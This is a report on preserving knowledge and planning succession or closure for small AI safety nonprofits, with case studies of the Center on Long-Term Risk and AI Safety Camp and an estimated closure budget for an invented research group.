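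Gates's transcripts have a similar advantage because they record the work itself. A newcomer can see what Gates said when a skeptical researcher raised an objection, and read the approximate script alongside it. Gates also gave general advice, such as to be friendly and to know the arguments well, but that is much harder to use without examples.

Even good examples may not be enough. Gates wanted to train other people to hold these conversations and found a couple of promising candidates, but nothing definite came of it while the Hub was operating. Lack of time and money may explain this better than the difficulty of the skill. Sandberg quotes a member of the Future of Humanity Institute who doubted that an administrator could recreate the institute by copying its structure, because so much depended on rare people and their intellectual culture. A new group could learn about that culture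 from an interview, but it would still have to find the people.

### Transcription and interviewing by AI

Orozco-Espinel (2025), in *Doing Oral History Is Slow Work. Can Artificial Intelligence Help? (Part 2)*, describes AI as incredibly useful for transcribing, indexing and interpreting interviews. The account is based on one history doctoral student's experience and doesn't measure cost or accuracy, but the benefit is easy to believe. A small team can now get a draft transcript in minutes and spend its time correcting it.

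Somebody still has to check the draft transcript carefully. In the published transcript of Hinton's interview, Galanos seems to describe discrimination against intelligent machines as "specialist," which is almost certainly a mishearing of "speciesist." It is unclear whether a person or a program made the mistake, but nobody caught it in review. Names and technical terms are the words most likely to be transcribed wrongly, and the ones a successor most needs to search for. A team could give the software a list of them before transcription. If the interview contains confidential material, the team should also use a program that runs on its own computer.

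When recorded interviews are easier to transcribe and search, private remarks in them are also easier to find. The Oral History Association's *Author Interview* (2026) describes access to collections of recorded interviews as fraught with ethical issues. It introduces Douglas Boyd, an archivist who designed a system for navigating such recordings. Boyd's piece in that year's special section on AI in the association's journal considers whether AI could make access more ethical. A model could flag names and personal details before an interview is released, so that a person can decide what to remove.

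Letting AI conduct the interviews is more controversial. Orozco-Espinel argues against automating this part of oral history. Gates's experience gives that view some support, since Gates thought the relationship between interviewer and interviewee strongly affected how openly they talked. A former colleague may also know to ask about an old disagreement that a program would miss.

However, an organization that closes abruptly may have no human interviewer available. An AI model could ask each person a few questions on their last afternoon, follow up on vague answers and save the conversation for the team to check. Staff may be less candid with a program their employer has set up, so they should be able to keep their own copy and decide later whether to share it. If a friend of the organization has an hour to interview staff the following week, they could read the conversations beforehand and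 ask about whatever people avoided.

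## Surviving a change of leaders: the Center on Long-Term Risk and AI Safety Camp

Interviews and handover packages help people who arrive after a team has gone, while succession planning is meant to help an organization continue after a leader leaves. The Center on Long-Term Risk lost two leaders in 2025, and only one of AI Safety Camp's founding organizers still runs it. Both organizations kept going, though neither seems to have published a succession plan.

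### What goes into a succession plan

A small nonprofit's succession plan can fit on a page or two. It needs to name an emergency deputy, list duties and access, state what the board allows, and arrange for overlap between the outgoing and incoming leaders.

The deputy takes charge if the director suddenly falls ill or quits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Without a Succession Plan, You’re Cruisin’ for a Bruisin’* notes that the person who steps in is sometimes the board chair or another senior executive. It also recommends planning for fundraising, because donors often leave or pause their giving when a new director starts. A nonprofit living on one-year grants would struggle through a pause, so the list of duties should include which funders to call in the first week. The list should also give the login or signature each duty requires.

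The board should decide beforehand what the deputy may do alone. For example, it might let the deputy pay salaries and renew existing services for 60 days, but not hire anyone or sign a lease. The bank also needs the deputy's signature on file, or the deputy won't be able to make those payments. If a fiscal sponsor employs the staff, the sponsor has to agree too.

An outgoing leader can overlap with a successor only if the outgoing leader gives notice. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, announced that its chief executive, Ernest Moniz, would stay in the job until a successor arrived and remain involved afterward. A small group might manage a month of overlap, which is long enough for the old director to introduce the new one to each funder.

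The Nonprofit Leadership Center's *A Quick Start Guide to Succession Planning for Nonprofits* covers emergencies, planned departures and the development of future leaders. Developing leaders can take years, and it is the hardest part of succession planning for a team of four or five.

### Estimating a bus factor

A table of tasks and people shows which tasks most urgently need a plan. In this invented team, Ruth is the director, Karl does research, Dina is the engineer and Omar runs operations. An entry means the person has done the task without help and has the access to do it again.

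| Task | Ruth | Karl | Dina | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for grants | Yes | | | |
| Talk to the contact at an AI company | Yes | | | |
| Approve payments | Yes | | | Yes |
| Run payroll | | | | Yes |
| Administer the cloud account | | | Yes | |
| Renew the domain name | | | Yes | |
| Run the tests on a new model | | Yes | Yes | |
| Score difficult transcripts | | Yes | | |

Six of the eight tasks each depend on one person. If the project needs all six, its bus factor is one, and any of the four people responsible for them could stop it by leaving.

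Researchers who study software usually apply a looser rule. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, looked for the smallest group of developers who were the main contributors to at least half of a project's files. The equivalent here is the smallest group whose departure would leave at least half of the tasks uncovered. No single departure would leave four tasks uncovered, but losing both Ruth and Dina would, so the bus factor under this rule is two.

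Suppose Omar becomes a second administrator of the cloud account and the domain name, and Dina learns to run payroll. The looser figure rises to three, because losing any two people would no longer leave half of the tasks with nobody able to do them. The strict figure is still one, because only Ruth can apply for grants and only Karl can score the hard cases. A small nonprofit should use the strict figure, since the looser one treats renewing a domain name as equal to raising the money for next year's salaries.

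Counting one person twice can make a team look safer than it is. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) calculated bus factors for 189.9 million software projects and found that they come out too high when developers use several names, because one person's work appears to belong to several people. A nonprofit makes the same mistake if it counts two administrator logins as two people when both belong to the director.

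### When software projects lose their main developers

Open-source software provides most of the evidence on what happens next, because anyone can see who changed the code and when. Avelino and colleagues examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that 57% had a bus factor of one. In 315 projects all the main developers had left, and 128 of those (41%) recovered when somebody new took over. Usually one person was enough, and in about two-thirds of the recoveries that person took over within a year.

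*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, including much less popular ones. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered. In the earlier study, 16% had lost all their main developers.

Popularity probably explains part of the difference, but so does how each study counted departures. Avelino and colleagues treated a developer as gone only if somebody else was still changing the project at least a year later, which leaves out projects that everyone dropped at once. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had contributed nothing for a year, which includes people who were taking a break or had finished the program. Losing the main developers isn't always a disaster. Avelino's earlier *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) asked developers whether their projects would be in trouble without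 the people it had identified. Developers from 24 projects agreed and those from 27 disagreed.

A nonprofit's chances may well be worse than 27%. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 developers who had rescued projects, and their most common motive was that they already used the software. They could start without a salary. A research group has no similar pool of users who could replace its director, and a successor needs to be paid from the first month.

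Of the 27 developers who answered the survey's question about obstacles, seven mentioned a lack of time and five had trouble getting access to the main repository, in some cases because its owners had disappeared. An owner can prevent the access problem in a few minutes before leaving.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Jesse Clifton, its executive director for about five years, stepped down in January 2025. He explained that he had come to think nobody can tell whether work on s-risks raises or lowers expected total suffering (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The three members of the conceptual research team had reached a similar view. The board and the rest of the staff had not, and wanted to continue.

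Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over. Cook, who had led the community team for a few months, became managing director. Taylor, who led the empirical research, became interim research director and planned to spend four months exploring other options before making a longer commitment. Clifton stayed on part-time, largely to help with the transition, though it is unclear for how long. Taylor left in August, about seven months after the announcement. Cook remained managing director, and Niels Warncke took charge of the empirical research.

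The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in its review of 2025 that it had clarified the focus of its two main research agendas during this period. The empirical researchers studied undesirable personas in language models, such as those that emerge when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it malicious in general. The conceptual work focused on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that should leave no party worse off. In a third line of research, the group studies when anyone can act against s-risks without making them worse. This looks like an attempt to answer Clifton's objection, and the group wanted to hire a researcher to continue it.

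The review names no research line that stopped, so outsiders can't easily tell what the group gave up for a clearer focus. Community building did shrink, which the review attributes to staff departures in 2024 and 2025. Cook's promotion from the community team probably contributed, since promoting from within leaves another job to fill, a serious problem for a small team. The group kept its summer fellowship and planned to hire a community coordinator in 2026.

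During the same year, staff published a memo summarizing earlier internal research on what makes an intervention robust. For outside collaborators, they also wrote up parts of an internal manual on acausal trade, a speculative form of cooperation between agents that can't communicate. The review doesn't connect either document with the departures, but a new researcher can now read them without finding whoever did the original work.

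The first handover looks at least partly planned. The successors were ready when Clifton's departure became public, both had already led teams, and Clifton had been discussing his doubts for about a year. Giving Taylor a temporary title was a sensible way to acknowledge that the arrangement might not last. After the handover, the new leaders still had to choose a strategy, which they described as their immediate priority. Public records don't show whether the board had a written plan, or whether it had chosen Warncke before Taylor decided to leave.

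### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp helps newcomers form teams and work on AI safety projects. Volunteers ran its first camp, which lasted ten days, in Gran Canaria in April 2018, and most of them were too exhausted to organize another soon. Some of the participants took over and arranged the next camp in Prague with a Czech group. According to AI Safety Camp, the first organizers had reviewed their mistakes in a 14-page internal document, and they gave their unspent money to the Czech group. They could hardly have counted on participants volunteering, but those who did had already attended a camp.

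The later crisis was financial. AI Safety Camp's *Funding case* explains that after FTX collapsed, the organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. In June 2023 they also froze a year's salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator had to leave. Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, who had both helped start the camp, ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

In January 2024, Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they had no savings left to draw on and would not run a tenth edition without funding. They estimated that a minimal edition, with two organizers working for four months, would cost $58,000. Donors eventually gave $65,500 through Manifund and $7,500 privately.

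A third organizer, Robert Kralisch, had joined by August 2024, when he, Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen asked for proposals in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch, 2024). That December, *Funding Case* (Ellen, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) announced that Linsefors would take a break from organizing and stay on as an adviser. The tenth edition ran from January to April 2025 and the eleventh a year later. Ellen and Kralisch now coordinate the program, with Ellen handling projects that aim to stop or pause AI development and Kralisch handling the conceptual and technical ones. In early 2026 they were raising money for a twelfth edition, and AI Safety Camp said it would look for another organizer only if it met the higher of its two fundraising goals.

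Much of the work repeats every year, which makes it easier to hand over. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* sets out the calendar:

- August: the organizers plan the edition.
- September: people apply to lead projects.
- October: the organizers help them improve their proposals.
- November: applications open for team members.
- December: project leaders interview applicants and choose their teams.
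- Mid-January to mid-April: the teams work on their projects.

The organizers also reuse a proposal template, which asks for a first step, a backup plan and any way the project could do harm. The template links to four accepted proposals from an earlier edition. The 2025 and 2026 invitations to lead a project share whole paragraphs, with small changes such as "Research Leads" becoming "Project Leads."

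Simplifying the program probably helped as much as documenting it. The organizers used to spend more time choosing team members than on anything else, partly because they often couldn't judge who suited a specialized project. Project leaders now choose their own teams. Linsefors also wrote that the camp had moved its website to Google Sites because that took the least effort to maintain.

Organizers can't use a template to judge whether a proposal is good. They give individual feedback on every proposal, which they described as the program's biggest bottleneck. Kralisch, an alignment researcher, worked on one edition with Linsefors before taking over most of this job, and could still ask her for advice afterward. That overlap probably preserved more of Linsefors's judgment than the documents did.

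The change from Linsefors to Kralisch therefore looks like planned succession, but it is unclear whether the camp recruited Kralisch to replace her or just needed more help. The rescue of the tenth edition was improvised and depended on donors answering a public appeal. Ellen is the only organizer who has been there throughout. One organizer estimated that without somebody committed for the long term, the camp would have about a 50% chance of ending each year. There seems to be no public plan for replacing Ellen.

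### How many nonprofits have a plan

Most nonprofits have no written succession plan. In a BoardSource survey cited in the Kansas City Fed's *Nonprofit Succession Toolkit*, 27% had one. In a more recent BoardSource survey, cited in Peterson's *Take the 'Suck' out of Succession Planning* (2025), 29% did. Among 22 American state and regional associations in Community Opportunity Alliance's *2025 Snapshot Data Sheet*, 23% had a written plan and another 13% had an informal one.

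Survey questions with stricter wording give lower figures. Charity Insights Canada Project's *Planning for Tomorrow* reports that 13% of Canadian charities said in 2026 that they had a well-defined plan, almost the same as in 2023. About 21% were working on one, as in every earlier year, so many of those plans may never be finished. Yet 39% of charities had changed senior leaders at least once between 2022 and 2025.

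These figures don't show that charities with a plan coped better, and nobody seems to have run a similar survey of AI safety nonprofits. Plans may also leave out what matters most. In Community Opportunity Alliance's *Leadership Jobs Are Opening. How Do We Create Career Pathways?*, leaders said that keeping relationships with funders and professional contacts was among the hardest parts of a transition.

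### When there is nobody to groom

In the 2026 Canadian survey, 42% of charities said they lacked the time or resources to develop a succession plan, and 31% said they were too small to justify one. These reasons are understandable, because a team of four can't keep a spare director, and preparing a researcher for a job that may never become vacant takes time away from research. Sometimes the director's judgment is most of what the funders are paying for. Written records such as a list of logins also wouldn't have repaired Coordinal's two co-founder splits. A group like that may do better to close while it still has money to finish a paper and sort its files.

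However, this argument only counts against grooming a successor, which is one part of succession planning. Adding a second administrator to an account takes minutes. The board can name a deputy at its next meeting, and the deputy can spend an afternoon checking that each login works. Sharing access creates some risk of theft or leaks, so the board might require two signatures for large payments and not share the most sensitive data. The deputy needn't be an employee, since a board member or a trusted person at another organization could fill the role for a few weeks.

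A group planning an orderly closure needs these precautions too. If only the director can approve payments and the director is in the hospital, nobody can pay the final salaries or the bill for the server that holds the data. The advance directive that Wilson recommends could name the same deputy, so that somebody has the authority to start the closure.

Small groups may also know more possible successors than they think. Cook and Taylor both started at the Center on Long-Term Risk as summer fellows, and some organizers of the second AI Safety Camp had been participants in the first. A research group with regular interns or collaborators could ask one or two of them whether they would consider taking over. If nobody wants the job, or no funder will pay for it, the board learns that it should plan to close before the director leaves.

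## What the practices cost a five-person nonprofit

Fairweather, an invented research group, gives a rough idea of what these practices cost. Its five staff study whether chatbots give worse advice to people who sound upset, and it can pay them for eight more weeks. It has two unfinished papers, one code repository and a sensitive dataset of 3,000 conversations in which 400 volunteers asked chatbots about their own problems, including their health.

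### What an hour costs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the average cost of professional staff in American private industry at $72.99 per hour worked. That is $50.53 in wages plus $22.46 in benefits such as paid leave, health insurance and payroll taxes. At $73 an hour, Fairweather's remaining time comes to:

5 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 1,600 hours
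1,600 hours × $73 = $116,800

The rate corresponds to a salary of about $105,000, and some groups pay more. Lucidodata's *The EleutherAI Institute*, a summary of an AI research nonprofit's tax filing, lists five staff who earned between $104,000 and $165,000. If a group pays everyone $165,000, its staff costs would be a little under 60% higher than those below.

### The eight-week budget

Every hour figure in this table is an estimate, as are the two cash figures marked "est." Nobody seems to have timed an AI safety group doing these tasks.

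| Task | Hours with eight weeks (est.) | Staff cost at $73 | Cash | Hours with two days (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing credentials | 8 | $584 | $110 | 5 |
| Asset inventory | 10 | $730 | $0 | 3 |
| Last-known-state documents | 24 | $1,752 | $0 | 4 |
| Archival deposit | 20 | $1,460 | $0 | 4 |
| Closing post | 16 | $1,168 | $0 | 1 |
| Final report | 20 | $1,460 | $0 | 1 |
| Five recorded interviews | 40 | $2,920 | $75 | 0 |
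| Named deputy | 6 | $438 | $0 | 1 |
| Privacy of the dataset | 30 | $2,190 | $0 | 6 |
| Legal review | 6 | $438 | $2,000 (est.) | 2 |
| Financial records | 6 | $438 | $150 (est.) | 3 |
| **Total** | **186** | **$13,578** | **$2,335** | **30** |

The interviews take the most time. Each one takes about two hours to prepare, an hour of conversation for two people, and two hours for each of them to check the transcript, which adds up to eight hours per interview and 40 for all five. The last-known-state documents are four separate pages, one for each of the two papers, one for the code and one for the dataset. Each takes about four hours to write, plus two for a colleague to try using it.

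The whole list takes about 12% of Fairweather's remaining hours. If the work takes twice as long as estimated, that rises to 23%, which is still manageable.

The papers are a bigger problem. Looking for work takes 320 hours if each person spends a day a week on it, and ordinary closing administration might take another 150. After those and the 186 hours in the table, 944 hours are left. If one paper needs 400 more hours and the other needs 900, Fairweather can finish the first, put the remaining 544 hours into the second, and post the second as an incomplete draft. Skipping everything in the table would leave 1,130 hours for the papers, which is still less than the 1,300 needed to finish both.

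### Storage, domain names and transcripts

Storage should cost Fairweather nothing. Zenodo allows 50 GB per record and any number of records, with another 150 GB to share among the larger ones (*Manage storage quota*, Zenodo's help page). Few small groups would need more, unless they want to keep the weights of large models.

Software Heritage keeps a copy of public code even if the owner later deletes the original. In *Downloading archived Git repositories from archive.softwareheritage.org*, Willison describes looking for a program that a British government department had released and finding that its repository was gone. Claude suggested checking Software Heritage, and Willison used the copy there to put the program back online. The archive doesn't check what it copies, so Fairweather should remove any passwords before making the repository public.

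The wholesale price of a .org domain name rose from $9.93 to $11.00 a year on 1 June 2026, the first increase since 2016, according to Domain Name Wire's *Org prices to increase on June 1* (2026). Owners can renew for up to ten years, and Cloudflare charges the wholesale price (*Buy .org domains with no added fees*), so ten years cost about $110. That doesn't cover the website or email, so somebody also has to move the pages to free hosting and forward the old addresses to a person who will answer.

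Transcription prices vary enormously. For five one-hour interviews, or 300 minutes, they come to:

| Service | Price per minute | Five interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rev, human transcriber | $1.99 | $597.00 |
| Rev, AI | $0.25 | $75.00 |
| OpenAI, GPT Transcribe | $0.0045 | $1.35 |

Rev's *Human Transcription Services* promises at least 99% accuracy for human transcripts and at least 95% for AI transcripts. An hour of conversation is perhaps 9,000 words, so the AI transcript could contain about 450 errors and the human one about 90. If each of the extra 360 errors takes ten seconds to fix, the AI transcript takes another hour of staff time, which costs $73. The human transcript costs $104 more per interview, so the AI version is slightly cheaper even if somebody corrects every mistake. OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* is cheaper still and accepts a list of technical terms, but a group has to call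 it from a program, so it would be easier for Fairweather's engineer to use than for its operations manager.

### Costs that are easy to miss

According to Third Bit, closing teams most often skip legal and administrative tasks, which are also the most likely to cause trouble later. The table allows for five hours of a lawyer's time at $400. Fairweather would mainly want to know who owns the code, whether it may share the dataset, and whether anything in the closing post breaks a contract. It might get this advice free, since Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Dissolving Your Nonprofit Can Strengthen the Sector* describes a director who planned a closure with volunteer lawyers.

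Protecting the volunteers' privacy takes longer than uploading their data. Staff have to reread the consent forms, remove names and other identifying details, and delete stray copies from laptops and cloud accounts. Aalto University's *Zenodo data repository* notes that Zenodo can restrict access to a dataset, but someone would still have to decide who gets access after Fairweather closes. If the consent forms rule out sharing, the group should preserve its questions and method, and delete the conversations when the forms require it.

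Someone also has to keep the financial records. American employers must keep employment tax records for at least four years, and bank statements may not be available to download after an account closes. Two encrypted drives, held by two board members, would probably be enough. The group must also close its accounts formally and find out whether it has to return or donate any money left over.

Answering questions afterward also takes time. Two hours a month for a year is 24 hours, or $1,752, which brings the full cost to $17,665. Former staff usually do this without pay, and most of it falls on the person who knew the work best. Third Bit warns people not to promise maintenance out of guilt. Fairweather could pay that person in advance for a fixed number of hours and post on its website the date when this help ends.

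The group could lose more hours to early departures than to any item in the table. Third Bit cites research on financial distress that found indirect costs, such as departing contributors and canceled collaborations, were much larger than legal fees. If one researcher leaves Fairweather three weeks early, the group loses 120 hours, nearly two-thirds of the table's total.

### With two days instead of eight weeks

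Five people have 80 working hours in two days, but they will spend many of those hours calling their families and looking for jobs. If half the time is usable, they have 40 hours, and the two-day version of the list takes 30.

The staff mainly cut the time spent explaining their work. They spend six hours instead of 100 on the last-known-state documents, closing post, final report and interviews. The post is reduced to a paragraph, and the report is replaced by an email asking the funder what it still needs. There are no interviews, and nobody tests the documents. Both papers stay unfinished, so the staff save the drafts and spend an hour writing notes on each.

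The dataset is affected most. Six hours is enough to make two encrypted copies and give them to trusted researchers, if the consent forms allow it, but not enough to remove identifying details, so those researchers may never be able to share the data with anyone else.

Archives can also be too slow. Software Heritage's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a request to save code from a well-known site such as GitHub should take a few hours at most, but that a less familiar site may take a few days to approve. In September 2026, *Zenodo performance* (Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge, 2026) warned that uploads to Zenodo might fail or take longer than usual. A team with two days should start its uploads on the first morning.

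### What Fairweather could have done earlier

About ten hours of work (an estimate, like the rest) would have made either closure easier, at a cost of $730:

- **A second administrator on every account:** one hour.
- **A named deputy:** six hours, the same as in the table.
- **Automatic archiving:** two hours. The engineer can set GitHub to ask Software Heritage for a new copy with each release, and can connect Zenodo to the repository as well.
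- **A better consent form:** one hour, to add a sentence that lets other researchers use the conversations under the same protections if Fairweather closes.

The sentence in the consent form is probably the most useful preparation for the time it takes. Without it, the staff might have to write to 400 volunteers for permission, and many would never reply. If the staff had two days left, the other three preparations would free about eight hours, enough for one of the interviews the short plan drops.

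Regular documentation is harder to justify. If all five people spend half an hour a month updating notes, that takes 30 hours a year and costs $2,190, compared with $1,752 for writing the last-known-state documents at the end. Regular updates make sense if new staff also use the notes, or if the group has good reason to fear an abrupt closure.

### What AI tools can draft

The table assumes that staff write everything themselves and use AI only for transcripts. With the AI tools of 2026, they might save about 50 of the 186 hours, or $3,650. A coding agent can install the repository on a clean computer, fix what fails, record which versions of other software the code needs, and write a README. It can also search the repository for passwords. A language model can draft a final report by comparing the grant proposal with the group's files, or build a first inventory from bills and account emails.

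Staff still have to check the reasons in these drafts. If the files show that Fairweather dropped an experiment in March but not why, a model may generate a plausible but false reason, and a successor can't tell that it's false. Someone who was there should confirm each reason or write that nobody remembers it.

A model can remove most names from the conversations, but it may miss someone who describes herself as the only heart surgeon in a small town. A person could read 200 conversations chosen at random, which takes about ten hours at three minutes each. If they find no identifying details, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the conversations contain any. But 1.5% of the 3,000 conversations is 45, so Fairweather should still restrict access to the dataset. It should also run the model on its own computers unless the volunteers agreed to let an outside company process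 what they wrote.

### Two more weeks of pay, or a small grant

Keeping all five staff for another two weeks would cost $29,200 (400 hours at $73 an hour). If each person spent one day a week job hunting, 320 hours would be left for work. The second paper needed another 356 hours, so the staff could nearly finish it in that time.

A small grant is better value when the group closes abruptly. After a two-day closure, 156 hours of work on the full list remain. A funder could pay former staff $11,388 to do it over the next few months, in evenings or between jobs. Paying only for the rest of the last-known-state documents, the archival deposit and the privacy work would cost $4,380 for 60 hours. The money would need to go through a fiscal sponsor if the nonprofit no longer exists, and former staff's new employers might object to the extra work.

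Funders outside AI safety sometimes pay for closures. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash* (2025) describes the Full Frame Initiative, an 11-person American charity that raised just over $1 million for its wind-down. One foundation gave another $20,000 just to document and share what the charity learned from closing. The charity plans to keep its website up for at least eight years, with more free material than before. But it had $1.6 million on its balance sheet a few months before it decided to close, and few five-person AI safety groups could negotiate with funders from such a strong financial position.

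Other examples of wind-down funding are scattered. The Packard Foundation lists a $200,000 wind-down grant to the Sacred Places Institute for Indigenous People. In 2025, the Altman Foundation awarded $300,000 over two years to support struggling New York nonprofits, partly by helping them wind down. Open Philanthropy's *Precision Development* records a $100,000 "exit grant" from 2021, but that grant marked the end of the funder's support, not the charity's closure.

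No AI safety funder appears to advertise wind-down grants. According to EA Funds, the new Transformative AI Fund invites applications from individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with new ideas. A closing group does not clearly fit any of these categories, but it could still ask. The Council on Foundations' *Funding a Dissolving Nonprofit* tells grantmakers that an orderly closure can be a good use of money, and suggests that they request a proposal showing how the organization would spend it. Fairweather's table would be a reasonable starting point for that proposal.

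Asking a current funder for permission to spend the rest of a project grant on closing may be quicker. *Closing Chapters, Opening Futures*, a guide from the Decelerator, a British service that helps organizations end well, recommends this and includes a template for the request. It also suggests going back to funders who recently said no, since some will pay for a good ending after refusing to fund another year. Fairweather should write to all of them in its first week, because a funder that takes two months to decide will answer after the salaries have stopped.
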